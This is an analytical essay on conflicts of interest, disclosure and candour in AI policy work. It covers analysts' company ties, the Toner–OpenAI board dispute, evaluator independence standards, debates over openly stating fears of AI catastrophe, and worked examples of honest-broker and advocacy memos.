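An analyst may have personal ties to the companies she writes about, regardless of who funds her employer. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines a conflict of interest as any situation in which financial or other personal considerations could compromise a researcher's judgement. By that definition, an honest analyst can have a conflict even if it never affects her work. Many people in AI policy have one because AI companies have employed so many of the people who understand the technology.

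### How each tie could affect an analyst

Shares create the simplest conflict of interest. If an analyst owns shares in an AI company, a rule that helps the company makes her richer, whether or not the rule helps anyone else.

Former employees often keep their shares, but even an analyst who sells hers may still have friends at the company, be proud of what she built there, or have left angry. A job she hopes to get is harder for readers to discover, because there may be no record of it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates this with two rag dolls who found an AI company. Andy gives his shares to his sister Ann and leaves to start an evaluation group. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. He worries that he will lose the job and any future evaluations unless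 his report is glowing.

Fees can have a similar effect. The evaluator Apollo Research generally charges clients market rates but refuses any payment that depends on its findings, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). That rule removes the most direct incentive to favor a client, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to please the client. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. An analyst who advises an AI company for a fee has the same reason to please the company when she writes about it.

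Some contracts restrict what an analyst can say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. A reader who saw a former employee criticise Google and Meta but not OpenAI could not have known whether such an agreement was the reason.

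Funders, like analysts, can have family ties to AI companies. When Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. The siblings later helped found Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that close personal ties can give staff useful context as well as create conflicts.

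Access to AI models is also valuable, and companies can withdraw it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes how developers decide who gets access and in what form, and how researchers who probe models risk losing it or facing legal threats. METR refuses money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free tokens to run their models. A think-tank analyst who relies on interviews with company staff has a milder version of this problem.

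### Helen Toner and OpenAI's board

A board seat gives an analyst a duty to the organisation she helps govern. Helen Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, when she joined OpenAI's board in 2021. In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper examined how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, for example by taking steps they could not reverse without loss. It contrasted OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which it linked to a rush among competitors, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot.

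The New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to Toner about the paper. US regulators were investigating OpenAI at the time, and he told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. A few weeks later the board, including Toner, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. In 2024 she said that after the paper appeared, Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection.

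Altman was right that outsiders would give a director's criticism extra weight, since they would assume she had inside knowledge. But OpenAI's board governed a nonprofit whose stated mission was to benefit humanity, so Toner's duty went beyond protecting the company's reputation. As an independent director, she held no OpenAI shares.

A reader who knew about Toner's board seat would mainly have worried that she would go easy on OpenAI, so her criticism was more informative than the same criticism from a competitor. Similarly, a legislator learns more from a safety group's opposition to a safety bill than from an industry group's. But the reader couldn't know whether a boardroom dispute had influenced the paper, or what Toner had learned as a director and had to keep confidential. She could have left the passages on OpenAI to Imbrie and Daniels and said so in the paper, but those passages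 would then have lacked the judgement of the author who probably knew the company best.

### Think-tank leaders on Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its public mission. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but they can elect members of its board. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, was one of the first trustees. He stepped down in December 2023, and Anthropic said he wanted to pre-empt conflicts with RAND's policy work. Two other think-tank leaders joined later: Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), in June 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in early 2026.

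A good argument for such appointments is that somebody has to choose the directors of a company that builds dangerous technology, and a trustee with no shares can vote for directors who would accept lower profits. Anthropic cited Fontaine's experience in national security, which few AI executives have.

However, both think tanks publish research on AI policy, and a trustee may feel responsible for Anthropic's success even if he earns nothing from it. CNAS, for example, studies export controls on AI chips, and Anthropic has argued for strict controls. CNAS researchers supported such controls before Fontaine became a trustee, so their agreement with Anthropic is not evidence that he influenced them, but a reader who learns of the connection later may wonder whether he did.

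Recusal, which means standing aside from work on which one has a conflict of interest, protects a think tank less well when the person standing aside runs it. A researcher writing about Anthropic knows that the leader may decide on her promotion, even if he never reads her draft. The think tank could let a deputy approve all work on AI companies and decide on the promotion of the people who do it. It could also disclose the trusteeship in every report that bears on Anthropic or its competitors. If those steps seemed too cumbersome, the leader could resign as a trustee, as Matheny did.

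### Five missing affiliations

Authors can avoid some suspicion by listing their jobs. Casper and colleagues name the five authors, out of seventeen, whose company ties were missing from the 2024 statement on evidence-based AI policy. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had co-founded companies: Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale), Gaël Varoquaux (:probabl) and Fei-Fei Li (World Labs).

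In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that "several authors have unlisted affiliations" and that the statement gave only their personal views. Casper and colleagues replied that the conflicts were still undisclosed, and they were right, because the note named neither the people nor the companies. A legislator's aide who read it would have had to look up seventeen people to find out who had the unlisted affiliations and with which companies.

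Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the ties "conveniently hidden". Pineau's job at Meta was publicly known, and academics often list only their university out of habit. The statement also called for developers to be more transparent, which many companies would rather avoid. The five affiliations don't make its argument wrong either, since the other twelve authors endorsed it too. But some of the rules for which it called for strong evidence could have applied to the five authors' companies, and readers should have been able to take that into account without doing their own research.

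### Why recusal doesn't work for beliefs

Kalkar and colleagues write that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. An ideological conflict arises when an analyst's commitment to a cause or theory could determine her conclusion before she has looked at the evidence. For example, an analyst who believes that AI might kill everyone can't get rid of that belief the way she could sell shares in an AI company.

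Financial interests also differ from beliefs in that shareholders gain from a report that raises the share price even if the report is wrong, whereas a belief that AI is dangerous may result from studying the evidence. Excluding everyone who holds that belief would exclude people who had studied the question and found cause for alarm. Excluding everyone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would be just as arbitrary. An institute that did both would be left with people who had no opinion, many of whom would know little about the subject.

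Recusal also works best when a conflict concerns one company. A former Google employee can recuse themselves from a study of Google and still work on one of Meta. But a belief about catastrophic risk is relevant to every company and almost every AI bill, so an analyst who recused themselves whenever it was relevant could do very little AI policy work.

Laws tend to address financial ties to AI companies, which are an easier problem than shared beliefs. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits from 2028. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. An auditor could meet that condition and still hold all the same views about AI risk as the people she audits. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that evaluators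 and company staff often belong to the same social circles and schools of thought, which could produce an ideological "monoculture".

Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have views, but want them to write down their questions and methods before testing begins, and to record and justify any later changes. An evaluator who expects to find deception then can't quietly loosen her definition of it after seeing the results. They also suggest mixing cases with known answers into evaluators' ordinary work. If an evaluator marked many harmless transcripts as dangerous, her supervisor would have evidence that she was biased towards finding danger. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) instead proposes that companies bring in several evaluation organisations and encourage them to report where they disagree.

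Policy analysts could adopt some of these methods. Before reading the evidence on audits, an analyst could write down which findings would persuade her to oppose them. Readers could then check her conclusions against what she wrote, rather than rely only on her assurance that she had kept an open mind.

### An analyst with unsold shares

Under METR's conflict-of-interest test, staff write down the full details of each conflict and what the person concerned contributed to the work. They then ask whether publishing all of it would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applied this test to the evaluators themselves.

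The test is useful for policy work too. Suppose an analyst left an AI company two years ago and still owns $2 million of its shares. She now earns $150,000 a year at a think tank, where she is writing a report that recommends licences for developers who spend more than a certain amount on training a model. If the proposal raised the company's share price by 5%, she would gain $100,000, or eight months' salary. Licensing could raise the price by keeping out smaller competitors, or lower it by delaying the company's products.

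An author's note saying that she "previously worked in industry" would fail the test because it leaves out the most important fact. A full disclosure would include the value of her shares, her choice of the spending threshold, and the names of any colleagues without shares who checked it. A reasonable outsider's judgment of these details would depend on what she did.

| Her situation | Would an outsider trust the report materially less? | What she could do |
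|---|---|---|
| **Owns the shares and chose the threshold** | Yes, because it decides which competitors need a licence | Sell the shares first, or leave the report to others |
| **Owns the shares but only explained how developers train models** | Probably not, if others wrote the recommendations | Disclose the shares and her part in the work |
| **Sold the shares before starting** | Probably not, unless she hopes to go back | Disclose the old job and any plans to return |
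| **Never owned shares but has warned of AI catastrophe for ten years** | Some readers would | Publish her reasons and ask a critic to review the draft |

Selling the shares is the cleanest solution in the first case, if she can. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and she may not want to give up an investment she expects to grow. If she keeps them, she could stand aside from work that affects the company, but a licensing law affects every developer, so she would have to avoid most work on regulating frontier AI. An evaluator with the same shares would only have to avoid evaluating that company.

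METR's test covers ties that nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship or a job application. But the people with the conflict usually decide what a reasonable outsider would think, and a real outsider such as Bak-Coleman may disagree. The think tank could reduce this problem by showing the analyst's written details to two or three people outside the organisation, including someone who opposes licensing, and asking what they think.

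Outsiders also need to know about an evaluator's conflicts of interest to apply the test. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation, and that the policy covers information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies. Evaluators have to accept some secrecy to see unreleased models. But if a company's conditions prevent an evaluator from describing a conflict, the evaluator should at least disclose that the conditions exist.

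### Lists, footnotes and separate institutions

The AI Evaluator Forum relies more on fixed rules. Its December 2025 standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. Kalkar and colleagues report that it also calls for people to recuse themselves if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company under evaluation. It is easier to tell whether an evaluator has followed a rule like that than to settle METR's question about reasonable people.

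But a fixed rule can leave out important conflicts. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1's check on employment overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He is right that a job offer can matter more than a few old shares. He is also right that AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from shaping an evaluation, but no conflict of interest policy could while companies choose their evaluators. The Forum isn't a detached regulator either. Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

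*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) shows how an author can disclose a new job. The index scored thirteen AI companies, including Google, on how much they reveal about their models. A footnote on the first page says that Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. It adds that he did no further work on the project and that a co-author independently reviewed his contributions. Two people had scored every item separately, agreeing 89% of the time, so no single scorer could easily have favoured Google.

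The footnote is much more useful than the vague note on the 2024 statement, even though Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang worked on both papers. A sceptic could still ask when Klyman first discussed the job with Google, because the team did its initial scoring in July and August. Other authors in his position could answer that question by giving the date they applied as well as the date they started.

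Kalkar and colleagues want a separate administrator, rather than the AI company, to choose and pay evaluators from a common fund that companies would be legally required to pay into. Evaluators couldn't sell advice to the companies they assess. If a company withheld information, the evaluator could report that there was too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so withholding it wouldn't let the company pass. These measures would address the incentives created by repeat business and future access, which AEF-1 doesn't address. They would take years to set up because many of the necessary institutions don't exist yet.

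The paper's four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and some also work for other evaluation groups. They argue that evaluators should examine everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risk, which would create more work for organisations like theirs. They list these affiliations on the first page, so readers can take this interest into account and still find the plan convincing.

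### What ties are good for

Strict rules reduce the supply of experts, because the people with conflicts are often the ones who know most. Kalkar and colleagues note that few people are qualified to evaluate frontier AI, and that many of them have worked for the companies or evaluated models under contract. Suppose an institute has six such experts, of whom two used to work at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at Google. If it bars them only from studying their former employers, it has at least four people available to study any company. If it bars everyone who has ever worked for an AI company, only two people are available.

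Contact with companies can also help researchers correct mistakes. Before publishing the transparency index, researchers sent each company its provisional scores and invited replies. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their information on about 19 of the 100 items, and their scores rose by almost ten points. The researchers published their reasons for each score, so readers who suspect that companies talked them into higher marks can check whether the scores were justified.

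A policy memo based on private conversations is harder to check. If an analyst writes that engineers at her old company think audits would take six months, the legislator can't question the engineers, and the estimate may reflect what they would like him to believe. The analyst's contacts are still valuable, because without them she might not have known to ask about delays. She could use what they told her to find evidence the legislator can check, such as how long earlier audits took.

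## Whether to state one's fears openly or hold back

Few officials will think less of an analyst for disclosing her shareholdings, but she may not get a second meeting if she says she thinks AI may kill everyone and governments should halt its development. Analysts who hold such views have argued for years about how much of them to reveal. They often treat two decisions as one: whether to tell officials what they fear, and whether to ask for everything they want. An analyst can be completely open about her fears and still ask for something modest.

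### The case for holding back

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a 501(c)(4) organisation that lobbied Congress about catastrophic risk from 2023 to 2025. In a fundraising appeal in May 2025, he wrote that congressional staffers responded to talk of a ban or pause on superintelligence research with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. When CAIP proposed mandatory audits instead, staffers invited it back, introduced it to senior colleagues and asked for its comments on draft bills. He thought a worldwide moratorium would protect people better if governments could enforce one, but he saw no way to bring it about.

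Others worry that speaking openly could harm an analyst's reputation. The communications manager of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that several people advised her to "hoard status and credibility points" and not risk any by being weird. An analyst who sounds extreme today might not be consulted later, when a crisis makes Congress ready to act. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* (2025), by a former CAIP staff member, cites Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who argues that an idea is hard to retract once it is public, so the first advocates on an issue can do lasting damage. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published dialogue, one participant says she used to condemn this sort of caution but became more sympathetic after moving to Washington.

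Green-Lowe's experience is the best evidence for restraint, but it mostly concerns policy demands rather than stated fears. CAIP told staffers openly that it worked on catastrophic risk, and it explained the danger in the same meetings that went well, but staffers balked at the ban.

### The case for candour

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They attacked people who privately wanted work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stop but publicly supported milder measures. Their main example of such a measure was "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise more safeguards as their models become more capable. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding your beliefs is lying if it predictably leads others to believe something false, whatever your intentions. They thought people should be honest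 about grave matters even if honesty seemed likely to increase the chance of disaster, though they also expected honesty to work.

Their strongest argument is that silence harms other analysts. People they spoke to had often told them that they were in the minority and that most of the AI safety community disagreed with stopping at once. Suppose a legislator consults ten experts, of whom six privately favour a halt but only one says so. If the legislator takes silence for disagreement, he will conclude that nine of the ten oppose a halt and that the tenth is a crank. The five who kept quiet have made speaking out riskier for the one who did.

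The most popular reply to the post objected to the word "lie", which most people don't use for keeping quiet. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up, called this kind of response disappointing. The reply also pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided she doesn't misrepresent her preference elsewhere. This is right, and it answers the charge that supporting a second-best policy is dishonest, but it doesn't defend people who conceal what they would prefer.

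MIRI spent most of its history on technical research. According to Stewart, who joined its communications team, it then grew more pessimistic about anyone finding a way in time to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem), and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop. In 2024 MIRI announced that it would try to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In the meantime it asked governments and companies to build an "off-switch", meaning the rules and controls they would need to stop development quickly.

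MIRI gave several reasons for being blunt. It thought that audiences notice when someone is manipulating them and that only the full message could motivate such drastic action. Many other groups were already building coalitions, and MIRI said that many of their staff agreed with it in private. It accepted that officials might discount its views or stop inviting it for a while. Unlike Leahy and Alfour, MIRI didn't say everyone had to follow its example, and part of its case was that other groups weren't speaking bluntly.

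Nate Soares, MIRI's president, went further in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which urges people in AI policy in particular to say what they believe. He thinks listeners adopt the speaker's attitude, so officials learn to treat an analyst's fears as shameful if she seems ashamed of them. That is plausible, but his evidence is his own experience of conversations, and people who choose to speak boldly may be more persuasive for other reasons.

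*The current bottleneck is political will not research* (2026) gives the best account of how analysts hold back. Its author, who heads the French think tank CeSIA, says nearly all the think tanks whose staff discuss existential risk freely with him obscure it in public. In one case, around ten organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that referred to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, not even cyberattacks. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own. It had also taken the page about risks off its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake. He favours candour, so he isn't neutral, but he is partly describing his own conduct.

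Concealment may also fail. Green-Lowe needed only a few hours and some public websites to list the people who work on AI governance in the United States. Suppose an analyst would lose two of her ten allies in Congress by admitting she wants a moratorium. If she hid it, she would lose none unless they found out, and then she would lose eight. Hiding it would lose her fewer allies on average only if the chance of discovery were below 25%. That chance is probably higher for someone who has signed open letters or posted on forums under her own name.

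### Silence, first steps and false reasons

Suppose an analyst publishes neutral work on audits of frontier AI while privately favouring a moratorium. She would be a stealth issue advocate if she argued for the moratorium while claiming only to report the science, but merely favouring it does not make her one.

An honest broker who privately favours an AI moratorium does not become a stealth advocate just by keeping quiet about it. She is supposed to leave her own choice out, and an official who knows this won't read anything into her silence. But she has to include the moratorium among the options and treat it as fairly as the others. She must also share her fears if the official asks how dangerous she thinks AI is, because he is asking about expert opinion and her estimate is part of the answer. The ten organisations' letter was worse than a broker's silence, since it argued for limits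 on AI but left out the danger that made its signatories want them.

Proposing a modest measure as a first step is ordinary politics if the analyst says it is a first step. Green-Lowe wrote publicly that a moratorium would be better than audits, and that CAIP's bill would help the government collect the data and hire the experts it would need to carry out a pause later. Opponents could use this to argue that audits were the start of something bigger, but they couldn't accuse him of hiding it. An analyst who asks for audits and never mentions anything stronger leaves officials to assume that audits would satisfy her. She could correct that with one more sentence in her memo. She would be lying if she told them that audits would make frontier AI safe while believing that only a ban would.

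Giving a false reason is the clearest case, and even the people Leahy and Alfour criticised said they avoided outright lies. An analyst who wants audits because she fears extinction might tell a senator that she wants them to protect consumers from fraud. If she presents the fraud as a research finding that requires audits, she is also a stealth advocate. She may also get the wrong law, because a senator who thinks audits are for catching fraud could reasonably exempt models that a company uses only internally, which may be the ones she fears most. CeSIA's head similarly warns that officials who never understood the reason for a recommendation can't defend it once it becomes inconvenient.

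Choosing which of one's true reasons to emphasise is harder to judge. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who favours light regulation, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that in some of his public writing he had stressed innovation and the spread of technology because those arguments suited the debate at the time. He believed them, but a long-term concern about power had motivated him more. Readers could test the arguments he published but couldn't tell what would have changed his mind.

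### Research or advocacy

Stating fears openly can change policy only if officials hear them, and Green-Lowe thought too few people were talking to officials. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts from 2025, he estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He thought advocates should outnumber researchers. He compared researchers to surveyors, who are useful to a crew of a thousand builders, but he thought there were so few advocates that the field was more like a crew of two, in which both people should be building. He also thought much of the research was too abstract for advocates to use.

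Green-Lowe counted people by job title, from websites and LinkedIn profiles, and left out CAIP's own staff of ten. The ratio of researchers to advocates depends heavily on how researchers spend their time. If they spent a tenth of it advising officials, and did it as well as full-time advocates, the ratio would fall to 2.4, and if they spent a quarter, it would fall to 1.4. Green-Lowe replied that part-time advocates are less effective, which is probably true of people who fly in for a few meetings but less so of think-tank staff who brief Congress every month.

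The series also roughly estimates the value of the field's work by multiplying the quality of its ideas by the power of its advocacy. If quality rose in proportion to the number of researchers and power in proportion to the number of advocates, an even split of the same 258 people would produce about 48% more value than the present split. Three advocates for every researcher would produce only 11% more. The formula therefore supports moving some people into advocacy, but not reversing the ratio. However, it is very simple. It does not account for advocates' ability to keep using old research, which favours hiring more of them, or for the harm a bad advocate can do.

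The former CAIP employee's estimate looks more lopsided because it covers spending across the whole AI safety field, including technical research. By that estimate, direct advocacy receives less than 3%, or about $20 million out of perhaps $800 million a year. This is a rough guess because many grants are private, and the post gives a range of 1% to 15%.

Funders had reasons for caution. A weak research project usually does no worse than waste money, but a clumsy advocate can entrench a bad law, turn one party against the cause or use up time an official would have given to somebody better. In the comments on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, another post in Green-Lowe's series, a reader argued that advocates had already turned Republicans against the cause by working through the Biden administration, whose executive order on AI made a previously neutral party hostile. Green-Lowe answered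 that the hostility was shallow and that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. Events have mostly supported him. By 2026 the Republican senator Josh Hawley had co-sponsored a bill to make developers test frontier models for loss of control.

A harder objection is that nobody knows how much advocacy achieves. CeSIA's head cites a study in which long doorstep conversations, among the most persuasive methods known, moved people's attitudes by only 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that officials need to hear the message many times from different people, but a funder could just as easily conclude that meetings are poor value.

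CAIP's record is inconclusive. It held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. In 2024 some donors wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. By May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, against an annual budget of $1.6 million, and Open Philanthropy, MIRI and several other funders had turned it down. It closed that year. The former employee blames funders for setting their standards too high, but also CAIP for hiring too quickly and for disagreements about direction that led two founding members to leave. Other advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, kept their funding, so CAIP's closure is weak evidence that funders reject advocacy as such.

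### The predictions after 2026

According to CeSIA's head, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by July 2026, up from a handful in early 2023. An analyst who raises the subject today is less likely to get blank stares than in 2024, which weakens the case for hiding one's fears. It is much less clear that candid analysts caused the change. CeSIA's head concedes that Anthropic's Mythos model, with its hacking abilities, may have raised officials' awareness more than all civil society groups combined, and says the officials he met worried only about cyberattacks.

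The November midterm elections made AI a mainstream political subject, mainly for reasons other than extinction. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes much of the backlash to data centres, and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against the data centre industry. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, although *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that more people cited other concerns, such as corruption and the cost of living. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a poll let voters name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres. An analyst who fears losing control of AI would be overstating this evidence if she told a legislator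 that voters share her fear.

Money for political work is also less scarce. Gage puts spending by super PACs on the safety and populist side at $44.4 million, more than twice the 2025 estimate for direct advocacy. But super PACs buy election advertising, and CeSIA's head points out that they rarely reach the hundred to a thousand people who make most of the decisions. There could still be a shortage of people who meet with staffers, as Green-Lowe described.

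The election helped the case for modest demands. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, if President Trump will sign it. That is close to what CAIP proposed and far short of what MIRI wants. CAIP had planned to have its bill and contacts ready for such a moment, but it ran out of money more than a year too early. An analyst who holds back now to keep her credibility for later also risks never getting to use it, especially if she thinks there is little time left.

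Bolder demands have also become more common. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, calling for a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI by itself. One of them was a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. MIRI's central prediction is that only the full message will produce strong enough laws, and this remains untested because no government has agreed to the worldwide halt MIRI wants. Even if Congress passes a testing law in 2027, MIRI can still reply that the law isn't strong enough.

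## Working practices that protect credibility

Officials will also judge an analyst by how she and her employer work, however much of her fear she reveals. Research organisations have adopted practices to answer doubts about bias and carelessness. A few have some experimental support, but the case for most rests on plausible arguments.

### Declaring a role and separating findings from advice

An author can begin a report by saying whether she is recommending a policy and what she thought about the issue before she started. Two sentences are enough to do this, and they address the suspicion that she is hiding an agenda. Some organisations declare a role for all their staff. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Head of US Policy*, GovAI seeks someone who will ensure that the institute deals with policymakers "as honest brokers" and who won't argue for "predetermined conclusions". Officials can hold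 GovAI to that promise, but they can't learn from it what a particular report's author already believed.

The evidence on whether analysts should declare their views is indirect. The activist scientist in Thürmer's study lost a little credibility by being open, and Nature lost the most trust among Trump supporters who hadn't expected it to take sides. An analyst may therefore do better to declare her view than to let officials discover it.

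Many organisations also separate findings from recommendations, so that a reader who rejects the advice can still use the research. Under RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, which date from 1997, recommendations should follow logically from findings, and researchers should document their assumptions and limitations. RAND narrowed its task further in *The Science of Gun Policy* (2018), which explains that good policy depends on constitutional rights, the interests of different groups and the likely effects of laws, but reviews only the evidence on effects.

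An AI study along the same lines would report how many flaws audits catch and how long they take, and leave legislators to decide whether the delay is worthwhile. Leaving out a recommendation may make the study less helpful to a busy legislator. It may also do little for trust, since most of the policy recommendations in Kotcher's experiment didn't hurt the scientist's credibility. The better reason to leave it out is that people who disagree with the author can still use her findings.

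### Comparing options without false balance

Analysts can address the suspicion that they have rigged a choice by including doing nothing in their list of options. Such lists plausibly raise trust, but each option takes time to research and read. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, the former State Department official Todd Moss recalls that the summaries he received in government were usually a page or less.

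Balance can mislead when the evidence is lopsided. If nine good studies find that companies' own safety tests miss dangerous flaws and one doesn't, a memo that gives each side a paragraph will make the question look open. RAND asks its researchers to treat different perspectives fairly but to weigh them "according to evidence". An analyst can list inaction as an option and still write that the evidence for relying on companies' tests is weak. On catastrophic risk, experts disagree about whether the evidence is lopsided, so she also has to explain how she weighed it.

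### A licensing memo, rewritten

Suppose an analyst wants her state to license developers who train very large models. She measures size by training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, and sets the threshold at 10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion. She writes to a legislator:

> Research clearly shows that training compute determines how dangerous an AI model is. The state must therefore require a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Without licensing, the public will have no protection from catastrophe, and licensing will not harm responsible developers.

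This is stealth advocacy because it presents a choice about values as something the research requires. As an honest broker, she would write an options memo instead. The probability in it is invented.

| The honest broker's memo | What she changed |
|---|---|
| "This memo compares five ways the state could respond to catastrophic risk from AI. It recommends none of them. I have supported licensing in the past, so a colleague who opposes it checked the list." | Stated her role and her earlier view |
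| "Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, but compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Developers can also improve a model after training, for example by letting it work longer on each question." | Replaced "the research is clear" with a finding and its limits |
| "I see a 90% chance that by the end of 2028 a model trained below the threshold will outscore today's best model on a standard biology test." | Added a forecast that readers can check, although it weakens the case for licensing |
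| "The state could leave the law as it is. It could make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, as California does. It could require yearly outside audits, as Illinois will from 2028. It could have a regulator supervise the largest developers without licensing them. It could also require licences above 10²⁶ operations." | Replaced "must" with five options, including inaction |
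| "Licensing would let the state stop a dangerous project before training began. It would also delay safe projects, and might favour large companies that can afford the application." | Gave the costs of her preferred policy as well as its benefits |
| "Licensing makes most sense if you would accept long delays to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. If you think delay would do more harm, published safety plans may suit you better." | Replaced "nothing to fear" with the value judgement behind each choice |

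A full memo would give the benefits and drawbacks of all five options. GovAI has published research she could use, including a forecast of how many models will exceed various compute thresholds through 2028 and a paper on regulatory supervision. She should also warn the legislator that Congress can override state laws. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on certain state AI laws, according to 80,000 Hours.

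As an open advocate, the same analyst would write:

| The open advocate's memo | What she changed |
|---|---|
| "I am asking you to require a licence for training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. My organisation campaigns for this law." | Put the recommendation first and said who was making it |
| "I believe that even a small chance of catastrophe outweighs several months' delay." | Stated the value judgement that "therefore" had concealed |
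| "Compute is an imperfect guide to danger, but the state can ask about it before training, when there is no model to test." | Replaced "the research is clear" with her actual reason |
| "Audits would give the public some protection, but only after the developer had built the model." | Withdrew the claim that licensing is the only protection |
| "Opponents say licences would favour large companies. I think a threshold this high would spare most small ones." | Answered a serious objection instead of dismissing it |
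| "I would change my mind if auditors could reliably catch dangerous models before anyone used them." | Said what evidence would persuade her |

If she works for a charity, this version would probably count as direct lobbying, but the options memo wouldn't.

The advocate's version is shorter and easier to act on. Moss says most of his policy work consists of private one- or two-page memos, often written to get one official to do one thing. Such a memo can be honest, but critics who never see it can't correct it.

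### Keeping score of forecasts

An analyst who writes that events "could" or "may" happen can be suspected of choosing those words so that nobody can prove her wrong. Giving probabilities answers that doubt, because they can be checked against what happens. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If she gives each of ten events a 70% chance and seven of them happen, her score is 0.21.

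| Probability given to each of the ten events | Brier score if seven happen |
|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.25 |
| **70%** | 0.21 |
| **100%** | 0.30 |

The forecaster who was certain of every prediction was right seven times out of ten but still scored worse than one who said 50% every time.

Explicit numbers also help officials see where they disagree with an analyst. In a 2025 GovAI report, Luca Righetti estimated how much AI could increase the risk of bioterrorism. He considered a case in which AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which he equated to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. An official who accepts the probabilities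 but expects a tenth as many deaths per epidemic can divide the 12,000 by ten.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed Righetti's report. Their median estimates were similar to his, but all the estimates were highly uncertain. Forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In another GovAI project, researchers found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts hadn't expected them to reach until after 2030. Officials can conclude that those experts underestimated the speed of progress, but not whether they are right about the danger.

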